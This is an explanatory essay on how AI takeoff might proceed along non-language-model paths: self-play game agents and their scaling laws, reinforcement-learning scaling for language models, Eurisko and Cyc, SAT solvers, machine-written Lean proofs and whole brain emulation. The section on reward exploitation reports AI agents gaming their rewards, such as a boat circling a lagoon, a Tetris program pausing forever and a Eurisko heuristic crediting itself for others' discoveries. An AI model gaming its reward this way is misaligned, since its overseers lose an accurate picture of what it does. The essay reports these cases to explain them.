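A network that learns from human games is trained to predict the expert's move, so it can't reduce its error by finding a better one. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a network of the same design on records of human games. This network was stronger at first and eventually predicted 60.4 percent of expert moves correctly, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. In self-play, the target comes from a search that usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the target improves whenever the network does. The opponent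 improves too, so the program always faces one that could beat it.

The same holds for text, though less strictly. A language model that reads a student's incorrect solution lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Most of what people write is far below the best human work, and nobody has written anything better. Gains from pretraining should therefore slow near expert level. Pretraining could still take a model past that level, because a model can combine the knowledge of millions of authors, and text records things that no author could have worked out alone, such as the results of experiments. Reasoning models, which caused the 2024 trend break, partly avoid this slowdown by learning from answers that a program can check.

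### Scaling laws for board games

A self-play run could still give warning if small runs predicted the results of large ones. Jones (2021) tested this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the test because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots and had them play around 700 million games.

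On every board, the agents played at random level until they had used a minimum amount of compute. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they played perfectly. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11×11 board should take about 49 times as much as a 9×9 one. Curves that Jones fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones.

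Jones had wondered whether there would be spikes, which might mean that an agent had suddenly discovered a key insight, but found none. The flat stretch at the start matters more for warning signs, because someone who watched only the 9×9 agents would have seen no progress for a while and would have needed results from the smaller boards to predict when it would begin.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did a similar experiment with two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times and rated about 2,000 agents. They found that an agent's expected score depends on the ratio between its training compute C₁ and its opponent's, C₂:

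E = 1 / (1 + (C₂ / C₁)^α)

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, so an agent with ten times the compute should score 78 percent. Applying the formula to Jones's results gives an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex and a score of 95 percent. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the games or the network designs explain the difference. Either way, a forecaster who used one game's exponent for another could be badly wrong.

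The team also found the reverse of what happens in language models, where loss is easy to predict and ability is not. The networks' playing strength followed a smooth curve, but their error on test positions from a program that solves the game did not predict it well.

### Games without an opponent

Most tasks have no opponent, so they have no natural Elo rating. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, show why an agent's score is a poor substitute. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets a point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge to reach 5 or 10 points, but needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20. The rules of the game therefore make its score rise faster at some stages than at others.

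Their solution is to measure a score by its price. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the smallest amount of compute that would train any model in the same family to the same score. This quantity, I, follows a law much like the ones for language models:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants that the team fitted for each game. The formula helps a developer divide compute between a larger model and longer training. But it can't predict a score that no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much compute such a score would take.

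The constants also vary between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2 than on a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. Part of the difference may come from how long an agent waits to learn whether an action was good. In the digit task, where the team could vary this delay, the number of interactions needed grew roughly in proportion to the delay once the delay was long. If this holds generally, agents will need a lot of experience to learn to do projects that take months.

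A team at Google DeepMind has since found a measure that extrapolates better. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, had agents play the same levels separately, counted the higher score as a win and calculated Elo ratings from the results. They studied StarPilot and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, and fitted a straight line of rating against the logarithm of compute. They then trained agents with 100 times more compute than any run used for the fit:

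| Game | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Being about 80 points too high is a good result for an extrapolation that long. Extrapolations of the ordinary game scores were much less accurate. The Craftax agent reached 54.0 percent on the benchmark, when the best published result had been 20.6 percent, though it used 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion. The jump would have looked sudden to someone who followed only published results, but the team had anticipated it from its own chart.

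The trend hides a reversal in Craftax, where a large network beat a small one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng's team thinks that the agents first learned to fight, then partly forgot how once they discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward. An agent's rating can therefore rise even as it loses a skill, which matters if people rely on that skill. The team doubts that a single scaling law will fit every environment.

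### Reinforcement learning on language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar curve in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they fitted an S-shaped formula to the share of problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

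R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61 percent. Suppose a model with that ceiling starts at 21 percent, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It will score 25 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 41 percent after 10,000, 57 percent after 100,000 and nearly 61 percent after a million. The team predicted the course of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part, and the result matched closely.

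This is the most useful of these laws for a company that trains language models, but its ceiling is specific to the training recipe and model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the same study, using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, did better than a smaller one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves predicted mathematics scores well up to twice the compute used in the fit, but were less dependable for coding and planning.

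Khatri's team tested the model on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not show whether a model that has learned to solve mathematics problems will become better at running a company. The game studies do not show whether skill transfers to different tasks either. Jones came closest by predicting performance on larger boards of the same game, but the agents for those boards were new. In 2018 Silver and colleagues acknowledged that systems highly skilled at one task often fail when the task changes even slightly.

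The lack of transfer is the main reason AlphaZero did not lead to a takeoff. It also makes this path hard to forecast. Suppose a company builds a training environment so varied that an agent has to learn general skills to do well in it. The agent's rating might rise smoothly throughout training, but the company could not use the earlier work on games to predict at which rating the agent could do research or deceive its operators. As Zheng's team points out, an Elo rating is meaningful only as a comparison within a group of agents.

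### Reward exploitation and the lack of customers

Weak game-playing agents gave one clear warning about how AI could go wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

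Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of similar cases since 2018. A program that was about to lose at Tetris paused the game forever. An agent playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that earned it nearly a million points. These agents were far too weak to do any harm, but researchers could see from their behaviour, years in advance and without any theory, that a system trained to maximise a score may not do what its designers intended.

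That warning depends on people understanding the game. Anybody can see that a boat going in circles is not racing. But in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, and the move turned out to be excellent. AlphaZero wins at shogi even though it moves its king to the centre of the board, which looks reckless to human experts. With agents this strong, observers often can't tell a brilliant move from an exploited bug until they see the result. Self-play agents also don't write out any reasoning in English for people to check.

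Weak agents also had almost no customers. Only hobbyists bought Go programs, to practise against, and an agent halfway through learning Craftax is no use to anyone. If self-play agents had led, there would have been no equivalent of the students who stopped paying Chegg, and regulators would have had little reason to take an interest.

Within days of AlphaGo's match in Seoul, South Korea announced that it would spend roughly $860 million on AI research over five years. By then AlphaGo had already beaten one of the best players in the world, and the government reacted because DeepMind had chosen to hold a televised match. Nobody was using AlphaGo, so the public would have learned nothing from its use if DeepMind had kept it private.

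### Building general agents from experience

Some of the people who developed these methods still expect them to lead. In April 2025 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that further progress will have to come from agents that act, observe the consequences and learn continuously over months or years. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of from human opinions of the agents' answers.

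Silver and Sutton concede that agents which learn on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, and that the agents' thinking might be harder to interpret. They also see a safeguard when an agent has to learn from physical events, because it can't learn faster than those events happen.

Both men now have companies. Silver's is London-based Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that investors valued it at $5 billion and that it aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 puts its first funding round, in April 2026, at $1.1 billion, a European record (*DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*, 2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes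 Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Outsiders can easily see spending and hardware on this scale, even if they can't see the agents.

Sutton's plans would be much harder to spot. In July 2026 he left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). A human brain uses about as much power. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data a big mistake. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep learning from the world itself.

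If they are right, a takeoff led by such agents might be fairly slow, because today's agents need so much experience. Hilton and colleagues estimated that their agents needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach a given level at Dota 2. To reach a level that takes a person 50 to 500 hours, an agent would need something like 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. A simulator can compress those years into days by running thousands of games at once. Agents in the physical world could also learn in parallel, but that would take thousands of robots, which people would notice.

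However, much valuable work needs no robots. A computer can run code or check a proof far faster than a person can, so mathematics and programming are already more like Go than like housework. An agent that learned general skills from such tasks could improve at close to AlphaZero's pace. If it also needed as little power as Sutton hopes, its electricity use and chip orders would not reveal it.

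## Symbolic systems: Eurisko, Cyc and logic solvers

Before the 2010s, many researchers who hoped to build a general AI expected to write it in logic, which would not have required millions of practice games or a data centre. A symbolic system is a collection of explicit facts and rules, with a procedure that draws conclusions from them. For example, a system might contain the fact that Ann and Bob sat next to each other and the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The procedure applies the rule to the fact and stores the conclusion that Ann and Bob know each other, which may trigger further rules. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat explained that formal logic lets a machine derive the same conclusions as a person. Making the machine derive them quickly enough is a separate problem.

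How fast a symbolic system grows depends on who or what writes its rules. Lenat first built Eurisko, a program that wrote its own rules, and then Cyc, for which a staff wrote the rules by hand.

### Eurisko

In 1976 Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas deserve attention. It began with simple notions about sets and worked its way to numbers and primes. A machine can easily derive endless true theorems from a set of axioms, but telling which ones mathematicians would find interesting is much harder, as Wolfram (2023) notes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. AM's heuristics did this well until the program reached fields where they no longer helped. It could not invent better ones, which Lenat and Brown call its ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

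Eurisko, AM's successor, treated heuristics as another subject to explore, which proved harder than Lenat had expected. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small edit often produced another sensible concept. The same edits to a heuristic nearly always ruined it. Lenat therefore broke each heuristic into labelled entries, such as when it applies, what it does and how well it has worked so far, so that a small change would usually produce a meaningful heuristic. One heuristic could then identify another that seldom worked and create a narrower version for Eurisko to try. Eurisko could also change the heuristics that made these changes.

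Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the space war game Traveller, in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. It tested designs in simulated battles and revised them based on the results. In 1981 it won easily and became the top-ranked player in the United States, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a new fleet.

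It is unclear how much of this was Eurisko's doing. Lenat regularly reviewed its results and discarded heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even 40 may be too high, because Lenat was promoting his software. Accounts of the winning fleet also conflict. A 1984 article describes 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, but in 2009 Lenat remembered a swarm of small boats with no defences. He did not release the code at the time, so outsiders could judge Eurisko only by two tournament results and his own account.

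Lenat himself could see more because he could read the rules. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and when he read it, he found that it only added its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. This was a clear early case of a program exploiting its own measure of success, more than thirty years before OpenAI's boat-racing agent did so by driving in circles.

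Eurisko's self-improvement ran out because each useful new heuristic led, on average, to fewer than one more. If a program starts with 100 heuristics and each leads to 0.8 new ones, it will stop at about 500. At 0.95 it will stop at about 2,000, and at 1.05 the number will keep growing. Yet in the first round the last two programs would find 95 and 105 new heuristics, a difference nobody would notice in practice. A version of Eurisko that kept improving might therefore have given hardly any warning, particularly as Eurisko needed only one researcher and very little hardware.

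In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson drew different lessons from Eurisko. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and Eurisko to one that fizzled. It could rewrite itself more thoroughly than a human can, but its changes were blind edits or came from simple rules, so they did not lead to enough further changes. He thought a system that understood its own design might do much better. Hanson thought that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take seriously Lenat's own conclusion from it, that clever architecture is overrated and AI systems learn slowly because they know so little.

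Eurisko's failure is good evidence that self-modification alone does not produce a takeoff. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, partly because nobody studied the failure properly. Dietterich, a computer scientist, complained that researchers had never run follow-up studies to explain the successes and failures of AM, Eurisko's predecessor. Haase, at MIT, recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM would therefore have been a false warning sign, at least for the next decade.

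### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat acted on his conclusion and started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes the premise from his 1989 book that "the more you know, the more and faster you can learn". Once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading ordinary text and, later, by doing its own experiments.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million handwritten axioms after a person-century of work. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post that quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, gives the most recent totals and a cost of $200 million.

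| Date | Statements in Cyc | Labour so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 person-years |
| 2017 | About 24.5 million | Well over 1,000 person-years |
| Totals in Liu's history | About 30 million | About 2,000 person-years |

Cyc grew by about 100,000 statements a year in its first decade and by about a million a year after that. Most of the faster growth came from extra labour. Each person-year produced 10,000 statements over the first million and 15,000, or about 60 per working day, over the whole 30 million. Output per person rose by only about half in several decades, although the counts are rough and a rule is worth more than a simple fact.

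A rival project could not have grown much faster without people noticing. If each person wrote 15,000 statements a year, writing 100 million in five years would have taken more than 1,300 trained staff. The project would have had to advertise for them, pay them and explain their work to its sponsors, so a government could have tracked this path to AI using only payroll records.

Cyc was forecast to reach a crossover at which it would learn more by reading than from its staff. To understand a sentence, a reader needs many background facts at once. Suppose a typical sentence requires ten such facts, and Cyc has each one with the same independent probability. Suppose also that staff add 2 percent of all common sense each year, and that a system able to understand everything would add 50 percent a year by reading.

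| Share of common sense entered | Sentences it understands | Added each year by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 11% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 35% | 17% |

In this example, reading overtakes hand entry after about 34 years, when Cyc has a little under three-quarters of the knowledge it needs. The rest takes less than three years. For the first 25 years, the knowledge base grows in an almost straight line, and someone who extended that line would expect the rest to take about fourteen years.

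Regular tests of how many sentences Cyc understood would have given a few years' notice. But the project had no established measure of this, and people instead quoted counts of concepts, statements and person-years, which did not predict the crossover. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. It had four times as many axioms by 1995 and eventually used about twice the labour, but the breakthrough never came. If it had come in 2015, most experts would probably have dismissed the announcement as another missed forecast.

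Weak versions of Cyc also had few customers. Businesses began to buy it in earnest only around 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described its use by financial firms. Cyc had flagged a possible case of insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other, so they presumably knew each other. Even then, staff had to interview a client's experts before the system was useful, whereas millions of people could try ChatGPT without help.

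Lenat wrote in 1995 that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary and that experience would settle the question. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* treats the question as still unsettled thirty years later. Language models have at least shown that a machine can learn from ordinary text without anyone entering common sense by hand first.

### Logic solvers

Other symbolic programs need hardly any hand-written knowledge, because all their power lies in the procedure. The best studied of these solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Given a logical formula, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true, or to show that this is impossible. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give this example:

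(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

A solver might guess that x₁ is true. The third bracket then forces x₂ to be true, the second forces x₃ to be false, and every bracket holds. If a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the other value. Since the late 1990s, solvers have also identified which choices caused each contradiction and added a new bracket that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but 300 allow about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try without these shortcuts. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, so even fairly weak solvers had paying users.

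Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much of the progress came from software. They ran old and new solvers on a 467 MHz PC from 1999 and on a server from 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
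| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. By this measure, software contributed slightly more than hardware, but each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Hardware and software also contributed roughly equally to progress in computer chess.

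The averages are also relevant to hardware overhang. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191. If the separate gains from hardware and software added up, the second figure would be only 121. If all the software improvements since the old solvers had arrived on a single day, they would have raised the average from 53 to 94 in 1999, but from 80 to 191 in 2019. This fits Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a late discovery causes a bigger jump, although the sizes of the jumps depend on the choice of problems.

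Part of the difference may arise because programmers write for the machines they have, a problem Christiano raised about chess engines. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected tuning for modern hardware, among other things.

Solver progress was only partly smooth. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, ran three decades of solvers on the same modern hardware. These are some of their results on problems from two competitions:

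| Solver | 2011 problems solved (of 300) | 2022 problems solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Böhm, 1992 | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp, 1997 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin, 2003 | 125 | 77 |
| SatELite, 2005 | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 213 | 201 |
| Kissat, 2021 | 245 | 284 |

On the 2011 problems, the largest jump came with Chaff, which solved almost three times as many as Grasp. On the 2022 problems, the largest came between 2003 and 2005, when the number solved nearly doubled. After 2008 progress was fairly steady on both sets. Two prominent researchers have said that the field has had no major breakthrough in close to two decades, and Biere and colleagues object that solvers keep getting faster. The table is compatible with both statements. Forecasters would date the main trend break differently depending on which problem set they used.

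Individual problems can show much sharper changes than these totals. When Fichte's team tried a modern solver on 241 problems from the early 1990s, it solved almost all of them in less than a second. Five large problems about parity (whether a count is odd or even) were still unsolved after 15 minutes, although they differed from easier ones in the set mainly in size. If each additional unknown doubles the search time, adding 16 unknowns turns a one-second search into one that takes 18 hours.

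How hard a formula is to solve depends on its ratio of brackets to variables as well as its size. In random formulas with three variables in each bracket, a solver quickly finds an answer when there are few brackets per variable and quickly finds a contradiction when there are many. The hardest formulas have about 4.3 brackets per variable, and a slightly higher or lower ratio can make them far easier.

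A symbolic AI that relied on this kind of search could go from failing at a task to finishing it in seconds after one improvement to its rules. Its developers could track its average score on a large set of tasks, but they would have trouble predicting when it would manage any particular one, such as finding a flaw in a widely used encryption program.

### Mathematics written by machines

In 2026 language models began to do the hand-entry work that had held back projects like Cyc, at least in mathematics. Lean is a symbolic system in which people write definitions and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. Translating a published proof into Lean, called formalising it, used to be extremely slow. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise one result in group theory, the Feit–Thompson theorem. According to The Next Web's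 *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

Dozens of Claude agents did that job in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the result at 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Lean's main community library. One researcher gave the agents occasional high-level instructions. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million that Anthropic later charged for Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

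By November, Fable 5.2 had formalised the theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof with general tools, so part of the speed-up came from using far more agents.

The company Axiom Math took on a larger task, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents also found 34 significant problems in the published proof, which the project had to resolve.

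People close to the work did not expect this. On 3 September, Han reported on a team at Tsinghua University whose AI system had written 994,000 lines towards the same classification in a little over six months. One member said that a complete formalisation was still a very long way off. At the team's pace, 43 million lines would have taken more than 22 years. Fifty-three days after the article appeared, Axiom announced that it had finished. Lines of code are a crude measure, since agents can write more than they need to, but that could not explain such a large error in the forecast.

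So labour no longer limits how fast a symbolic system can grow, if a machine can check what goes into it. Lean, for example, rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But Cyc consisted largely of statements that no program can check this way, such as that people who sit next to each other know each other. Agents could write millions of these statements in a week, but somebody would still have to find the false ones.

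Machine entry also weakens the two warnings that hand entry gave. It requires no large payroll that people might notice, although the agents still run on chips that somebody has to buy. Anyone can still read the rules in principle, as Lenat did when he caught Eurisko's idle heuristic, but reading Axiom's proof at one line per second would take a person about six working years.

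## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and copying it in software. The brain already has common sense, so researchers wouldn't have to put it into words as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think and behave much as the original person did.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour, but an emulation has to produce it through the same internal causes as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either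 remember the event or report that it did not.

### Scanning, translation and compute

An emulation project needs three things:

1. Scanning. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The result has to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another.
2. Translation. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is known as proofreading. The finished map of neurons and synapses is a connectome. Researchers then have to work out how each part behaves, such as how strongly a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. This step depends on neuroscience, because a picture of a synapse doesn't directly show what it does.
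3. Compute. A computer updates the state of every neuron and synapse thousands of times a second and exchanges signals with a simulated body.

Whole brain emulation does not require a theory of intelligence. A programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without learning the rules of the games it runs, and Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain emulator could work the same way. They assume that below some level of detail, the brain's workings make no difference to behaviour. If there is no such level, emulation may be impossible.

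### Levels of detail and their cost

The roadmap lists eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. These are its estimates for running one human brain in real time. The dates show how soon $1 million would buy enough computing power, first by the trend for supercomputers and then by the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second (FLOP/s) | Earliest date |
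|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Experts at a 2007 workshop mostly expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough, and the compute requirements across that range differ by a factor of ten million. The entry for level 4 seems to contain an error, because the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second.

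Projections from the supercomputer trend were too optimistic. By 2019, $1 million was supposed to buy 10¹⁸ operations a second, but machines reached that speed only in the 2020s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a typical supercomputer of that decade at $600 million. The 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus AI cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, enough on paper for a hundred emulations at level 4. A single emulation would need a hundred such clusters at level 5 and 100,000 at level 6.

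Estimates that count only operations also understate the difficulty of brain emulation. Peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, processing becomes 243 times as fast, but memory transfer only about 10 times and links about 5 times. A brain simulation constantly sends small signals between distant parts of the machine, so its speed depends heavily on memory and links.

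### Why the last input matters

An emulation can't run until all three inputs exist, so the last one to arrive determines both when the first emulation can run and what happens next.

Suppose that emulating a human brain in real time takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, a $600 million machine can supply this, and compute per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the roadmap's estimate for supercomputers.

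If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a project might have a good scan and a good model of neurons when $600 million still buys only a tenth of the speed needed for real time. Its first emulation would take ten years to simulate one year of thought. After 3.7 years, the same money would buy a real-time emulation, and about ten years after that, the price would fall to $1 million. That leaves about 14 years between the first working emulation and one that costs about as much as a skilled employee. Mouse emulations would give an earlier warning. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that affordable mouse emulations would come 11 to 19 years before human ones.

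If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, say 15 years after a machine that can run an emulation in real time became affordable, the same $600 million would run about 11,000 copies on the first day. If the program can be spread over enough chips, the project could instead run 110 copies at a hundred times human speed, each doing a year's work in under four days. A mouse emulation would then give much less warning of a human one, because the discovery that made it possible might also work on an existing human scan.

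If scanning comes last, the hardware overhang is just as large, but the first project may have scanned only one or two people. All 11,000 copies would then share those people's skills, loyalties and faults.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew 100,000 random scenarios to see how often each case would occur. The arrival date in each scenario was the latest of three dates:

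T = max(T_compute, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For compute, Sandberg randomly sampled the level of detail, centred on the voltages and currents within neurons, with a spread of about one level. The budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion, and the price of compute followed an S-shaped curve fitted to historical data. Large-scale scanning research would start in the next 30 years and take about 10 years, give or take 10. Neuroscience research would start at the same time, but its duration had a wider spread of 30 years because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

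Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of prices and with a plain exponential curve:

| Compute forecast | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Input that came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Compute 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, compute 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually compute |

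These dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrived. Hardware never became good enough in 20 percent of scenarios with the main data and 51 percent with the older data.

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy when the technology first arrived. If compute was the last requirement to be met, it would buy at most one. Otherwise it could buy far more, and the upper quarter of the distribution began at several billion. The most extreme cases combined a late discovery with an unexpectedly simple brain, and Sandberg was unsure how much weight to give them.

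Replacing one set of historical prices with another drastically changes the conclusions about the shape of takeoff, because neuroscience replaces compute as the input that most often arrives last. Sandberg, however, writes that the alternative forecasts don't change the conclusions drastically. He also says that the model is largely a way of combining his own guesses, and that a late breakthrough in neuroscience, like a late discovery in AI software, might come after most people have stopped following the field.

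### Warning signs along the way

Emulation has an unusually clear series of intermediate steps, because nature supplies brains of many sizes:

- An emulated worm, with about 300 neurons, would show that translation works at all.
- An emulated fly, with about 140,000, could show whether memories survive. Researchers could train the fly before scanning it and test whether the copy still responds as trained.
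- An emulated mouse, with about 70 million, would show that the method works on mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to trigger massive investment in human emulation.
- Emulated parts of a human brain, such as a patch of visual cortex, would test the method on human tissue.
- Scanning a whole human brain would take facilities the size of chip factories, with thousands of microscopes.

Progress in scanning is fairly easy to measure. Researchers had mapped the worm's neurons by 1986 and the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain by 2024, so the largest complete map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. Extending that line gives a mouse in about 2063 and a human in about 2107. Two points make a poor trend, though, and most of the improvement came from software that traces neurons automatically. The human labour that remained shows how uneven progress has been:

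| Map | Neurons | Proofreading (person-years) | Neurons per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a female fly's brain, 2020 | 22,000 | 50–100 | 220–440 |
| Female fly's whole brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | 4,200 |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 44 | 3,800 |

Proofreading a mouse brain at 4,000 neurons per person-year would take 17,500 person-years, and a human brain would take more than 21 million. A human scan therefore has to wait until machines do nearly all the proofreading, and by then there will be no huge workforce for outsiders to notice. The microscopes and data storage would still be conspicuous. Recent fish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The raw images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

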